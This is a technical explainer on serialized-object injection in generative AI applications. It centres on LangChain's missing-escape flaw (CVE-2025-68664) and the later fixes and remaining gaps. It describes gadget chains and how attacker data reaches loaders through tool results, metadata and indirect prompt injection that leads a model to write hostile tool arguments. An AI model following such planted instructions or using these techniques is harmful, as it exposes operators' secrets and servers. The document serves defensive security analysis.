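# Serialized-object injection into generative AI systems

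## Serialization, and why rebuilding an object can be dangerous

Serialized-object injection is an attack on programs that save objects as text or bytes and later rebuild them. The attacker supplies input that looks like ordinary data, such as a chat prompt, a field in a web request or the output of a tool, and a program that later processes it turns part of it into a live object the attacker chose. Depending on what that object can do, the attacker may read secrets, contact other machines or run commands on the server. The attack is more than a decade older than today's chatbots, but applications built around language models create new opportunities for it because they save and reload a lot of loosely structured text, much of it from strangers or from the model itself.

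An object, in programming, is a bundle of data together with the functions that act on it, and a class is the template for making such objects. Take a calendar program with a class called `Reminder`. One particular reminder holds a text and an hour, and it can do things: ring, snooze, delete itself. It lives in the program's memory and vanishes when the program stops. Serialization turns it into text or bytes that the program can store or send, and deserialization rebuilds it from them. Frohoff and Lawrence (2016), in *Deserialize My Shorts*, list the usual reasons for doing this: passing data to another program, passing it to the same program's "future self" through a file or database, and handing out tokens such as web cookies, which leave the server and come back. In JSON, a common text format, the reminder might look like this:

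```
{"text": "Water the plants", "hour": 9}
```

A program that reads this line back gets a dictionary, a plain table of names and values, rather than a `Reminder`. The round trip (serializing a value and then deserializing the result) has kept the data but lost the class, so the dictionary can't ring or snooze. Programmers usually want the object back, and the methods for restoring it differ in how much the stored text controls the process.

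### Three kinds of loader

Someone who controls the text given to an ordinary JSON parser controls only the simple values it produces. According to the Python documentation's *json* page, the standard decoder returns dictionaries, lists, strings, numbers, true, false and null. A hostile document can still use up processor time and memory, and a value of an unexpected type can make careless code behave wrongly. Esser (2009), in *Shocking News in PHP Exploitation*, showed a login check in the web language PHP that accepted the bare value "true" as both the administrator's name and the password, because PHP's loose comparison treats "true" as equal to almost any string. The example used PHP's own format but involved no objects.

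Data-only formats also exist for large arrays of numbers. Their loaders return plain values or arrays and never build arbitrary objects. The AI company Hugging Face released one for storing models, called safetensors, in 2022. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes a safetensors file as containing the size of its header, then a JSON header with the names and types of the arrays, then the numbers in binary. The format cannot store functions. A drawback is that developers cannot save a model's architecture in it either.

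To get a `Reminder` back, the text has to record the class. Here is the same reminder in an invented format:

```
{"$make": "Reminder", "text": "Water the plants", "hour": 9}
```

The field `$make` is a marker key, a reserved field that marks this dictionary as the description of an object. The reviver, the part of the deserializer that acts on the key, looks up the class `Reminder`, passes it the remaining fields and replaces the dictionary with the finished object. Python's JSON module has a hook for this. The programmer supplies a function, and the decoder calls it on every dictionary in the document, including nested ones, and replaces each dictionary with the function's return value. The Python documentation gives an example that uses the hook to turn dictionaries with the marker key `__complex__` into complex numbers. LangChain, a widely used framework for building AI agents, uses the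 marker key `lc`.

Nothing in such a text shows who wrote the marker. If the calendar lets users attach a dictionary of notes to a reminder, and the program stores those notes unchanged, a user can put `$make` among them and choose which class the reviver builds and what values go into it, within any limits the reviver sets. That choice is of no use to an attacker if the class only represents complex numbers, but it may be very useful if the class opens files or network connections as soon as it is constructed.

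Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, goes further, because loading a pickle can call functions. Some objects can't be rebuilt just by copying their saved fields back, so Python lets a class define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a callable (a function or a class) and the arguments to give it. On saving, pickle records the callable's name and the arguments. On loading, it calls the callable with those arguments to create the object, as the Python documentation's *pickle* page explains. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a pickle as bytecode that a small virtual machine executes. The relevant instruction, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments off a stack and makes the call, according to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024). That study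 concerns model files, but the instruction works the same way wherever a program loads a pickle.

An attacker can write the bytes by hand, without starting from a real object, because by default the loader imports any class or function that the bytes name. The bytes contain only the function's name and its module's name, not its code, but Python's standard library already contains functions that start other programs. Anyone who controls a pickle that a server loads can therefore usually run commands on that server before the application receives any value to inspect. Slaviero (2011), in *Sour Pickles*, called this a known flaw that "moonlights as a powerful feature", and reported applications whose developers either did not know of it or did not believe that anyone could alter their stored pickles. The second mistake matters more for AI agents, which keep a lot of stored state.

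### Object injection, gadgets and allowlists

Object injection means getting a program that expects plain data to rebuild an object chosen by an attacker. Casey and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover an attacker who can arbitrarily modify an object's properties. The injected object can do harm only if some code acts on it, though constructing it can be enough.

Suppose the calendar program also has a class `LogFile`, meant for the calendar's own logs, whose constructor empties the file at a given path and opens it for writing. An attacker who can name this class after `$make` can wipe any file that the calendar has permission to write. That makes `LogFile` a gadget, which is a permitted class or function whose construction or later use does something an attacker wants. Attackers often need more than one gadget. Frohoff and Lawrence describe chains that begin with a "kick-off"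 gadget, which runs during or after deserialization, pass through helpers and end in a "sink" that executes the attacker's command. The classes only have to be available to the application, even if it never uses them, and a program that pulls in dozens of libraries makes thousands available.

The natural defense is an allowlist, a list of the classes that a deserializer is permitted to build. It reduces the risk but may not remove it. If the calendar saves its logging setup along with its reminders, `LogFile` has to be on the list, and an attacker can still use it as a gadget. A programmer can add an allowlist to pickle by overriding the function that looks up names, and the Python documentation gives an example that permits five built-in types and refuses everything else. Trail of Bits dismiss such restricted loaders as ineffective against dedicated attackers. That seems too harsh for a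 list of five harmless types, but about right for a list long enough to load real machine-learning objects, since each added name could be another gadget.

Checking an object after rebuilding it does not help. *Friday The 13th JSON Attacks* (Munoz and Mirosh, 2017) examined Java and .NET libraries that built whatever object the JSON named and only then tried to convert it to the type the program expected. The conversion failed, as it should, but the attacker's code had already run.

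The standard name for the flaw is CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software and hardware weaknesses published by MITRE. The *CWE-502* entry covers any product that deserializes untrusted data without sufficiently ensuring that the result will be valid. The April 2026 version marks the weakness as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology but gives no figures. MITRE recommends allowlists but warns that they are not enough on their own, because people keep discovering new gadgets. MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks includes *CAPEC-586* (2017), "Object Injection", which lists a single prerequisite, that the application deserializes data before validating it.

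These attacks predate AI agents. PHP's `unserialize` function could rebuild objects from user input, and Esser had searched for years for a useful way to exploit this. By 2009, PHP 5 had introduced destructors, methods that run when a program discards an object, and more applications shared large frameworks full of classes that had them. With classes from one of these, the Zend Framework, Esser could upload files and, from version 1.8.0 of the framework, execute arbitrary PHP code. Esser blamed the applications that called `unserialize` on user input, not Zend. The next month, *PHPIDS Unserialize() Vulnerability* (Esser, 2009) reported the same mistake in PHPIDS, an attack-detection filter that, up to version 0.6.2, unserialized a cookie the attacker could write. *Utilizing Code Reuse/ROP in PHP Application Exploits* (Esser, 2010) then introduced the name "property-oriented programming" for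 the technique of chaining existing objects through their fields. In January 2015, Frohoff and Lawrence presented gadget chains from common Java libraries, which they released as a tool called ysoserial. Few people noticed until late that year, when other researchers used the chains against WebLogic, WebSphere, Jenkins and other well-known products. As the number of vulnerable applications grew, several security experts, including Munoz, recommended secure JSON libraries as a replacement. Munoz and Mirosh later tested this advice and found that it held for simple JSON but failed once libraries added type markers. Of the ten libraries in their summary table, six wrote such markers by default and four did so when a developer switched them on. They concluded that the format is irrelevant. An attack needs a library that calls methods on types the attacker controls, and enough available classes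 to find a gadget among them.

### Where a generative AI application rebuilds objects

This can happen in more places in a generative AI application than in the calendar. Suppose a user asks a company's assistant to compare two suppliers from their websites. The request arrives over the network, usually as JSON. An agent framework, the library that runs the assistant's loop, wraps it in a message object, adds instructions and earlier messages, and sends everything to the model. The model runs inside a serving engine, a separate program that loads it onto specialised chips and answers requests, often from many applications at once. The model may reply with text for the user or with a tool call, a structured request to run a function with certain arguments. In this case, the function fetches a web page. The framework runs it, adds the page's contents to the conversation and calls the model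 again. Along the way, the framework may save the messages and its own progress as a checkpoint, so that the assistant can resume after a crash or the next morning. (Machine-learning engineers also use "checkpoint" for files of model weights, which are different.) Programs serialize and deserialize data at several of these steps, and at most of them the data includes words that the application's developers did not write.

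Gurple, a catalogue of attacks on generative AI systems, lists the attack as entry G-1.1.1. In Gurple's *Exfiltration Through Deserialization*, the attacker starts from a safe serialized object in the format that the application expects, edits it so that the change passes unnoticed through deserialization, and includes it in the input. Any point that lets such an object in will serve, and the object may arrive "disguised as regular text or data" so long as something deserializes it afterwards. The catalogue sorts these entry points into four doors:

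- the front door: programming interfaces, user interfaces, sensors, and connections to monitoring tools
- the side door: the supply chain, meaning deserialization flaws in the libraries an application depends on
- the back door: data storage
- the hidden door: indirect sources, agents' tools, infrastructure events, and two protocols, the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools and Agent2Agent for connecting agents to one another

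Under sensors, the entry notes that an attacker could print a serialized object on a t-shirt and hold it up to a camera, or dictate it to a voice assistant. Either attack works only if later code passes the recognised text to a loader that builds objects, so the entry points matter less than the path from them to a deserializer. The definition is also loose on this point because it describes the model as processing the serialized objects. A model takes in and produces text, and the code around it does the deserializing. In Gurple's own case study, the application stores the model's output and rebuilds an object from it when it loads the record again. The entry is mainly about stealing data, though its case study adds that a rebuilt template object could run code if the application later renders it.

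The disguise takes two forms in AI systems. One is a dictionary that looks like ordinary data, such as a message's metadata or the arguments of a tool call, but contains a marker key. A person reading it would see only a slightly odd field name. The attack works only if a reviver later acts on that key. The other form is a run of encoded bytes inside a text field. Base64, a common encoding, writes arbitrary bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols, so a text field can carry a pickle. In an example from MITRE, a server takes an authentication token from a request header, decodes it from Base64, unpickles it and then verifies its signature. Because the signature is inside the pickle, the attacker's functions run before the server can check it. Some model servers accept prompt embeddings, numerical vectors sent in place of prompt text, as encoded bytes of this sort. A filter that searches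 requests for suspicious field names would find nothing in the encoded bytes, because the names appear only after decoding.

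## How plain data is mistaken for an object

The calendar's saved text stores object descriptions and users' own data in the same format, and the reviver can tell them apart only by the marker key. JSON has a similar problem with quotation marks. They open and close strings, so a quotation mark inside a string would seem to end it early, and JSON requires a backslash before it. User data that resembles a marker also needs escaping, which means wrapping it so that the loader reads it back as data. A standard JSON library won't do this because it treats `$make` as an ordinary field name.

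### A ten-line serializer

The calendar program can save its reminders with ten lines of Python:

```
def describe(obj):
    return {"$make": type(obj).__name__, **vars(obj)}
def revive(d):
    if "$make" not in d:
        return d
    return CLASSES[d.pop("$make")](**d)
def dump(x):
    return json.dumps(x, default=describe)
def load(text):
    return json.loads(text, object_hook=revive)
```

`CLASSES` is the allowlist, which contains only `Reminder`. Python's `json.dumps` writes dictionaries, lists, text and numbers without help. It calls `describe` only for a value it can't write, such as a `Reminder`, and `describe` returns a dictionary with the class's name under `$make`. When the JSON is loaded, `json.loads` calls the reviver, `revive`, through its hook.

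Users can attach notes to their reminders in a field that accepts any nested dictionary or list. The table shows what happens to an ordinary note, a note that imitates the marker, and a real reminder.

| Value saved | Text from `dump` | Result of `load` |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary `{"room": "4B"}` | `{"room": "4B"}` | The same dictionary |
| Dictionary `{"$make": "Reminder", "text": "Lunch", "hour": 12}` | `{"$make": "Reminder", "text": "Lunch", "hour": 12}` | A `Reminder` |
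| A real `Reminder` for lunch at 12 | `{"$make": "Reminder", "text": "Lunch", "hour": 12}` | A `Reminder` |

With the imitation, the program wrote a dictionary and read back a `Reminder`, although nobody had tampered with the text in between. `Reminder` is harmless, so this is only a confusing bug, but if `CLASSES` also contained the file-wiping `LogFile`, a note could wipe a file.

A dictionary that imitates a `Reminder` produces the same text as a real one, so no change to `load` can distinguish them. The fix has to go into `dump`, which runs while both values are in memory and their types can still be checked.

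A safe serializer satisfies `load(dump(x)) = x` for every plain value x. A plain value is a string, a number, true, false, null, a list of plain values, or a dictionary with strings as keys and plain values as contents. The ten-line version satisfies the equation until a dictionary contains the key `$make`, and then it can fail even on harmless data. For example, the note `{"$make": "sandwiches"}` crashes `load` because `CLASSES` has no class named `sandwiches`. A loader that never built objects would satisfy the equation, but the difficulty is satisfying it while still restoring real reminders as reminders.

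To add escaping, the programmer chooses a second reserved key, say `$plain`. Before writing any text, `dump` now walks through the value. A real `Reminder` becomes a description, as before. A dictionary that contains `$make` goes, whole and unchanged, inside a new dictionary whose only key is `$plain`. The imitation then becomes:

```
{"$plain": {"$make": "Reminder", "text": "Lunch", "hour": 12}}
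```

When `load` reaches a dictionary whose only key is `$plain`, it returns the contents unchanged, without searching them for markers. The user gets the original dictionary back, including the odd field name. The ordinary note and the real reminder give the same results as before.

The walk has to enter lists, or imitations inside them will go unwrapped. A note whose only key is `$plain` also needs a wrapper, since `load` would otherwise remove a layer of the user's own data. `load` can no longer rely on the hook in `json.loads`, because the hook works from the inside out and would turn the inner dictionary into a `Reminder` before reaching the wrapper. Instead, `load` has to parse the text first and then go through the result from the outside in.

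The equation then holds for every plain value, by induction on nesting depth. Strings, numbers and other simple values pass through unchanged. A dictionary that needs a wrapper gets one, which `load` removes without changing the contents. Any other dictionary keeps its keys, and any list keeps its order. Their contents are less deeply nested, so they come back unchanged by the induction hypothesis.

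The equation covers only text that `dump` wrote. An attacker who can edit the stored file can leave out the wrapper, and `load` will build the object. But an attacker who can supply only a string cannot inject an object through this serializer, even before the repair. If the whole imitation is typed into a text box, `json.dumps` puts it in quotation marks and it loads as a string. The attack needs an actual dictionary, which is why free-form fields matter so much.

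### The missing escape in LangChain

LangChain's serializer had the same design and the same flaw. Its `lc` format lets a developer save a prompt template together with the model it feeds and rebuild the pair later. According to LangChain's guide to saving and loading objects, the format also keeps secrets, such as API keys, separate from an object's other settings and lets one version of the library load what another version saved. The serializer turns each object into a dictionary with the marker `lc`, a type, a list that gives the location of the class, and the arguments for its constructor, which may themselves contain objects. The saved location can still identify a class after the class moves. For example, `AIMessage`, the class for a model's replies, is now in a different package from the one in its saved name, and LangChain's *load* reference page describes a mapping from the old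 name to the new location.

Two functions write this format. `dumps()` returns text and `dumpd()` returns a dictionary. Before the fix, LangChain's `dumps()` passed its argument to Python's `json.dumps` along with a function for describing objects, just as the calendar does. Python calls that function only for values it can't write by itself, so a plain dictionary never reached any LangChain code that treated `lc` as special. `dumpd()` had the same gap because it called `dumps()` and parsed the result. To read the format, LangChain's `loads()` gave `json.loads` a reviver as its hook.

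LangChain's messages have two free-form fields, `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, for extra information about a model's reply. According to *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), the copy of the advisory in the public database OSV, these fields are the most common attack route because an attacker can influence them by manipulating the model. The advisory lists a dozen affected uses, including several ordinary features that save and reload messages automatically. LangChain's guide had already warned developers to load only trusted input, but this was little help because the dangerous text came from the application's own call to `dumps()`, and most developers would trust their own program's output.

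Yarden Porat, a researcher at the security company Cyata, found the flaw, CVE-2025-68664, also called LangGrinch. Porat writes in an account for Cyata (2025) that other researchers had already studied the library's tools and integrations extensively, but that its core had yielded very few findings. Porat worked backwards, looking first for functions that could do damage and then for ways to reach them. `load()` was an obvious candidate. After quite a while, Porat knew that anyone who controlled its input could extract secrets from the server. Porat kept auditing in the hope of finding a way to run code as well, and eventually noticed a missing step in the serializer.

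Porat calls the bug "the absence of code" and points out that it sat in a heavily scrutinized framework for two and a half years. A missing line is harder to spot than a wrong one, particularly for someone auditing `load()` and not `dumps()`. A round-trip test could have exposed the bug without anyone reading the code, if it had tried a dictionary with an `lc` key or used property-based testing, which generates awkward values automatically.

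Porat reported the flaw through the bug-bounty platform Huntr on December 4, 2025, and LangChain's maintainers acknowledged it the next day. They published the advisory on December 23, according to GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), though Cyata's timeline gives December 24. The advisory rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. LangChain awarded Porat $4,000; its largest earlier bounty had been $125. According to Tokarev's *LangDrained* (2026), the data-security company Cyera reported the same flaw on December 10. The advisory credits Porat with the `dumps()` bug, and Tokarev and another researcher with findings that led to further hardening.

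NIST's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists langchain-core versions before 0.3.81 as vulnerable, along with versions 1.0.0 to 1.2.4 in the newer release line. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fix the flaw. OSV's entry lists only the older release line, so a scanner relying only on that entry would pass version 1.2.4 as safe. Cyata advises checking which version of langchain-core is installed, since other LangChain packages depend on it.

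The repair follows the pattern of the `$plain` wrapper. Supermodel's *dumps()*, a copy of the new function on a site that documents source code, adds a step that passes the value through `_serialize_value()` before Python writes any JSON. In Supermodel's *_serialize_value()*, the function writes the usual description if a value is a genuine LangChain object. If the value is a plain dictionary with an `lc` key, the function places it unchanged under a new key, `__lc_escaped__`. It goes through other dictionaries and lists item by item. According to Supermodel's *_validation.py*, a dictionary whose only key is `__lc_escaped__` also gets a wrapper. LangChain's documentation now describes `loads()` as parsing the text before reviving objects, which is the order a wrapper needs.

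The same documentation states that LangChain treats only dictionaries produced by its own objects as objects, and everything else as user data. The repaired `dumps()` is intended to make this true of the text it produces. It can't be true of text that an attacker wrote by hand, and it isn't true of text that an application saved before upgrading, in which a dictionary that imitates an object still has no wrapper. In both cases, the application depends on the tighter default limits that the same release placed on what `load()` builds and looks up.

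### The JavaScript version

Porat's report also led to a second advisory, CVE-2025-68665, published on the same day for LangChain's JavaScript library. JavaScript's standard function for writing JSON, `JSON.stringify()`, calls an object's `toJSON()` method if it has one. GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025) places the fault in LangChain's version of that method, which did not escape free-form data in an object's constructor arguments. The fixed versions are 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 for the @langchain/core package, and 0.3.37 and 1.2.3 for the langchain package. The new code uses the same `__lc_escaped__` wrapper as the Python library.

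The escaping in JavaScript protects less than in Python, however. Python's `dumps()` escapes any dictionary passed to it. In JavaScript, the escaping belongs to LangChain's own objects, so a developer who calls `JSON.stringify()` on an ordinary dictionary of user data gets no escaping. The advisory's demonstration does this and never calls `toJSON()`, so the wrapper would not affect it.

*LangChain load() is basically eval()* (2026), a critique from the security-training company SecDim, makes the broader objection that `load()` is still an interpreter, because its input determines which classes it builds and which secrets it fetches. The critique argues that escaping blocks one route of attack but doesn't change this design. The title exaggerates by comparing `load()` to JavaScript's `eval()`, which runs any text as program code, whereas `load()` can build only classes that the developer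 has made available to it. But LangChain has largely accepted the point about untrusted text. Its Python documentation now asks developers to treat saved objects as "executable configuration rather than plain text", and its JavaScript documentation tells them never to call `load()` on input from users.

SecDim is less convincing when it dismisses escaping as treating only the symptom. An application that saves and reloads a message needs it to come back unchanged, and a stricter `load()` would not achieve that while `dumps()` still wrote the same text for two different things. Loading a file from an untrusted source is a separate problem that escaping does not solve.

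### A loophole for secrets

The Python escape had its own flaw, which LangChain fixed in May 2026. When LangChain saves a model object, it leaves out the API key and writes a placeholder with the key's name. The placeholder is a dictionary with an `lc` marker. The serializer must not wrap it, because the loader would then return it as plain data instead of filling in the key. LangChain uses a function called `_is_lc_secret` to recognise genuine placeholders. According to OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), attackers could get past this check, so their object descriptions went from `dumps()` to `loads()` without a wrapper.

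Suppose a calendar reminder needs a password for a mail server, and `dump` replaces the password with a placeholder, a dictionary with `$make` set to "secret" and a `name` field. The programmer then exempts any dictionary with exactly these two fields from escaping. If the check for this exemption doesn't cover the contents of `name`, a user can put a whole object description there. The outer dictionary passes as a placeholder, the description inside it gets no wrapper, and a loader that searches nested dictionaries will build the object.

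The May advisory describes the effect of LangChain's bug but not how the bug works. Cognis, a separate framework written in Rust, contains a port of LangChain's checks, and its version of the function has a gap of this type. The function requires exactly three keys and fixed values for two of them, but accepts any value for the third. Its tests check that it rejects a placeholder with the wrong type, a missing key or an extra key, but they don't cover an unexpected value for the third key. If the port is faithful, LangChain's Python function had the same weakness.

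OSV credits the discovery to an account that appears to be Porat's and mentions a similar report from someone else. The fix is in langchain-core 1.3.3 and 0.3.85, published four and a half months after the original repair, so anyone who last upgraded in December still has the loophole. The advisory, CVE-2026-44843, mainly concerns older features that allowed `load()` to build too many kinds of object, and covers the loophole as a related issue.

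Escaping works only if it covers every value that could pass for a marker, and with this exception the serializer again classified some dictionaries by how they looked. Stricter validation helps, but a user of the calendar could still copy a genuine placeholder exactly, and inspecting the dictionary would not show who had put it there. A better rule would depend on where the placeholder appears. LangChain's classes already list which of their constructor arguments are secret, so a serializer could accept placeholders in those arguments and escape anything that looks like one elsewhere.

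### The comparison with Log4Shell

Tokarev compares the LangChain flaw to Log4Shell, the vulnerability in the Java logging library Log4j that caused an international emergency in December 2021. When a log message contained certain expressions, written with a dollar sign and braces, Log4j replaced them with values it looked up. One kind of lookup could load a Java object from any server on the internet. An attacker who got an application to log such an expression, for instance by entering it as a username, could often run code on the application's server. Log4Shell had the maximum severity score of 10.0, and Tokarev cites an estimate that it affected 93% of enterprise cloud environments.

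The comparison explains the cause well. Both libraries treated a reserved sequence inside ordinary data as an instruction, during an operation that developers thought of as record-keeping. The attacker's data could reach either library through a component that the application's developers had barely thought about. Log4j's first fix was also incomplete, and its maintainers had to publish another within days.

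The remedies differ, though. Log messages had no real need for lookups, so Log4j's maintainers could remove them from messages. LangChain needs its marker to support saved objects, so it has to rely on escaping, which may not be applied everywhere. The consequences differ more. Log4Shell let attackers load new code from their own server, whereas LangChain's loader builds only approved classes from installed packages, and Porat found no way to run code through `loads()` alone.

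Log4Shell was also much easier to trigger. Any string could carry the attack, which took effect as soon as the application logged it. In LangChain, the attacker's input has to become a real dictionary inside a free-form field, and the application then has to save it and load it again.

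## How attacker text reaches the deserializer

A string that contains a complete object description is still a string after it is serialized and deserialized, so it becomes dangerous only if some step parses it into a dictionary before it reaches the loader. An application's vulnerability usually depends on whether it has such a step.

LangChain's code supports this. In Supermodel's copy of the repaired serializer, the saving function returns strings unchanged. In LangChain's source from before the December 2025 fix, `load()` goes through dictionaries and lists, passes each dictionary to the reviver, and returns anything else unchanged. The related function `loads()` parses its input text once, but does not parse the strings inside it.

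The demonstration in the December advisory calls the wrong function. It serializes a hostile dictionary with `dumps()`, which returns text, then passes that text to `load()`, which LangChain's reference page describes as the function for already-parsed JSON. At the time, `load()` would have returned the same text, and the next line, which looks up a field in the result, would have raised an error. The flaw is real, because `loads()` does parse text, but the demonstration, which Gurple reprints unchanged, doesn't show it.

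### Three inputs to the calendar

Suppose the calendar program now has a chat assistant and still uses the ten-line serializer without escaping. A user wants the program to build a `Reminder` where it expects plain data, and tries the same description in different places.

The user first types it as a chat message. The program saves the message like this:

```
{"message": "{\"$make\": \"Reminder\", \"text\": \"Lunch\", \"hour\": 12}"}
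```

On loading, the reviver receives one dictionary, whose only key is `message`, and leaves it unchanged. The only effect is an odd-looking message in the conversation.

Next, the user asks the assistant to attach the description to tomorrow's reminder as a note. The assistant has a tool for this, `add_note`, whose `note` argument accepts any dictionary. The model writes a tool call and the framework parses its arguments:

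```
{"note": {"$make": "Reminder", "text": "Lunch", "hour": 12}}
```

The description is no longer in quotation marks, so the program now holds a nested dictionary. When it saves the note and loads it again, the reviver builds a `Reminder`. The attempt fails if the model puts the description in quotation marks, leaves out the strange field or refuses. It also fails if the developer has set the tool to accept only text for `note` and the framework enforces that.

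Finally, the user bypasses the assistant and sends a request to the calendar's web interface, with the description as a nested dictionary in the `note` field. The web framework parses the request body before any of the calendar's own code runs. The program then saves the note, loads it and gets a `Reminder`. This works every time because it doesn't depend on a model's output.

With the repaired serializer, the notes from the tool call and the web request would both come back as dictionaries.

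### Where text becomes a dictionary

Porat, writing for Cyata, lists model output, user input, external tools and retrieved documents as sources of untrusted dictionaries. These sources differ in who writes the dictionary, and especially in whether a model has to.

Attacker text in a request body can reach the deserializer without passing through a model. If the application accepts a free-form field and passes it on, whoever can send the request controls every key and level of nesting. An attacker with that access doesn't need indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page, and which can't alter a request that has already arrived.

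Attacker text can reach the deserializer through tool results, a route that is easy to overlook. Suppose an assistant looks up a supplier through a web service that answers in JSON, and the tool parses the answer into a dictionary. Anyone who runs the service or can write a record in its database can choose part of that dictionary's contents. The model only has to call the tool, which it may do in the normal course of its work. The attacker doesn't need prompt injection, because the dictionary can go from the tool into the application's records without the model rewriting it. LangChain once prevented this by accident, because the code that recorded a tool's result first turned it into a string. A change on GitHub deleted the line that did this, apparently so that developers could receive structured results. The deletion was reasonable for that purpose, but it let a tool's dictionary into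 the records as a dictionary.

A retrieved document usually has two parts, a text and a dictionary of metadata such as its title, date and source. An attacker who contributes a document controls the text, but the text stays a string unless a model copies an object description from it into something that a parser reads. What the attacker can put in the metadata depends on the code that imports documents. If that code fills in a few fixed fields with strings, the metadata can't hold a nested object description. If it copies whatever metadata came with the file or database record, the attacker can supply one directly, without the help of a model.

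Tool-call arguments are different because the model writes them. Model providers commonly send them as JSON text, which a client library or the framework parses. The attacker therefore has to get the model to write the description in an argument that accepts arbitrary dictionaries. An attacker who is a user can ask the model to do this directly. Indirect prompt injection can also be enough if the model reads the attacker's page, follows its instructions and has a suitable tool.

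Much the same is true of structured-output parsers. A developer who needs a program-readable answer asks the model to reply in JSON and runs the reply through a parser. The parser turns model text into a dictionary by design, so an attacker who influences the reply, directly or through a document, can influence the dictionary. A parser that accepts any valid JSON keeps whatever the model wrote, while one that accepts only a fixed set of fields with simple types leaves no place for an attacker to add an extra object.

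Response metadata is the hardest route to judge, although the December advisory in OSV calls it the most common. The provider's server, rather than the model, generates much of the content in `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, such as token counts and the reason the model stopped. A prompt can change a token count but can't turn it into a nested dictionary. The route is more plausible where an integration copies model-written structures, such as parsed tool calls, into `additional_kwargs`. The advisory gives no example of a provider whose responses would allow the attack. Someone who runs the model's server, or a proxy in front of it, can put anything in either field without using a prompt.

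### What an attack needs

An attack succeeds only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The attacker controls structure and not just text. In the calendar, this fails for the chat message and holds for the web request.
2. The structure survives until it reaches the deserializer. A step that converts the field to a string, or keeps only the fields it knows, breaks the chain here.
3. Some code deserializes the structure as an object description. An ordinary JSON parser doesn't, and a loader that meets an escaped dictionary shouldn't.
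4. A class that the loader may build has an effect the attacker wants, either on construction or later. A `Reminder` has none, while `LogFile` would do.
5. The effect reaches the attacker or causes harm by itself. A secret copied into the server's memory is of no use to an attacker who never sees it, whereas a wiped file is a loss whoever is watching.

Removing any one of the five conditions stops a particular attack, but some are harder to check than others. A tool that scans for vulnerable library versions can help check the third and fourth conditions but not the first two, which depend on the team's own code. An attacker can also find the pieces in any order. Porat, for instance, found the missing escape last. An application that meets four of the conditions today may therefore meet the fifth after a single library change.

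### The twelve paths in the December advisory

For the third condition, the December advisory lists twelve uses of LangChain that could deserialize an attacker's data. They fall into seven groups, based on where the data is held before loading.

| Where the data waits | Affected uses | What the attacker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming records | `astream_events()` in version 1, `astream_log()` | Data that enters or leaves a step of the agent |
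| Message history | `RunnableWithMessageHistory` | Data in a conversation turn |
| Caches | Caches from the langchain-community package | A model response that the cache keeps |
| Vector and document stores | `InMemoryVectorStore.load()`; `create_lc_store` or `create_kv_docstore`; `MultiVectorRetriever` with byte stores | A document, most likely its metadata |
| Recorded runs | `StringRunEvaluatorChain`, `LangSmithRunChatLoader` | A run or message that someone later evaluates or reloads |
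| Hub downloads | `hub.pull` | A published prompt |
| The developer's own code | `dumps()` or `dumpd()` followed by `load()` or `loads()`; `load()` or `loads()` directly on untrusted data | Whatever the application accepts |

Streaming reports an agent's progress while it works, so the loader may run within seconds of the attacker's input. The newer version 2 of `astream_events()` is not vulnerable, according to the advisory. With stored data, the delay can be much longer, and the loader may run in another program. For example, a document that a stranger uploads in March might do nothing until a colleague's script reloads the store in June. With a cache, one person's request can load a response that someone else caused the model to write.

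In most of these groups, LangChain itself wrote the saved text, and the fault was the missing escape. Hub downloads are different because whoever publishes a prompt to the LangChain Hub, a library of shared prompts, writes the whole object description. An attacker there doesn't need to disguise an object as plain data, so escaping doesn't help. The only new protection for these downloads in December was the stricter limits on the loader.

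The hub problem came up again in July 2026, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026), which concerns the software kit for LangSmith, LangChain's service for recording and testing agents. The kit's functions for downloading prompts rebuilt the objects in them. A developer could fetch a public prompt by its owner and name, and OSV notes that earlier versions treated it the same as one from the developer's own organization. The record lists a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and marks the attack as requiring user action, since someone has to download the prompt.

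### The paths that the December fix missed

LangChain's maintainers published the advisory for CVE-2026-44843 on May 8, 2026, with a severity of 8.2. It covers three interfaces: `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, `astream_log()` and version 1 of `astream_events()`. All three were on the December list, so anyone who upgraded in December had good reason to think they were fixed.

As an agent works, LangChain records each step as a "run", with the step's inputs and outputs. The streaming interfaces pass these records to the application, and the message-history class also uses them. In older code on GitHub, that class calls `load()` on a run's inputs when the run ends, to find the messages it should store. Some parts of LangChain had already converted their data with `dumpd()` before recording it. According to a comment in LangChain's older streaming code, the later deserialization call was there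 to undo this conversion.

But other parts recorded values without converting them. Supermodel's `_get_chain_outputs()`, for example, puts the output of a chain (a sequence of steps) into the record unchanged. If that output contains a dictionary that imitates an object, the dictionary reaches `load()` without passing through `dumps()` or `dumpd()`, where the December release had added the escaping. The repaired serializer was meant to satisfy `load(dump(x)) = x`, but here the program in effect computed `load(x)`, which that guarantee did not cover.

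The stricter limits in the December release should have been a second line of defence. By default, `load()` now built only classes from LangChain's core package, but the streaming code didn't use the default. Supermodel's *_get_standardized_inputs()*, a copy made after the December release, calls `load()` on a run's inputs with `allowed_objects="all"`, and Supermodel's *_get_standardized_outputs()* does the same for outputs. This setting permits every class on LangChain's own list of loadable objects, including other companies' chat models, but not arbitrary Python classes. The May advisory in OSV calls this broader than these interfaces needed. The developers presumably chose it so that existing applications would keep receiving every kind of object in their streams.

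The calls left the other new defaults in place, so secrets were still not loaded from environment variables and Jinja2 templates, which can run code, were still blocked. December's simplest theft, in which the loader replaces a placeholder with a secret, should therefore not have worked through these calls after the upgrade. But attackers could still make the loader build unexpected objects. The advisory's example is a chat message attributed to the model but containing the attacker's text, which the history class could store and show to the model in later turns.

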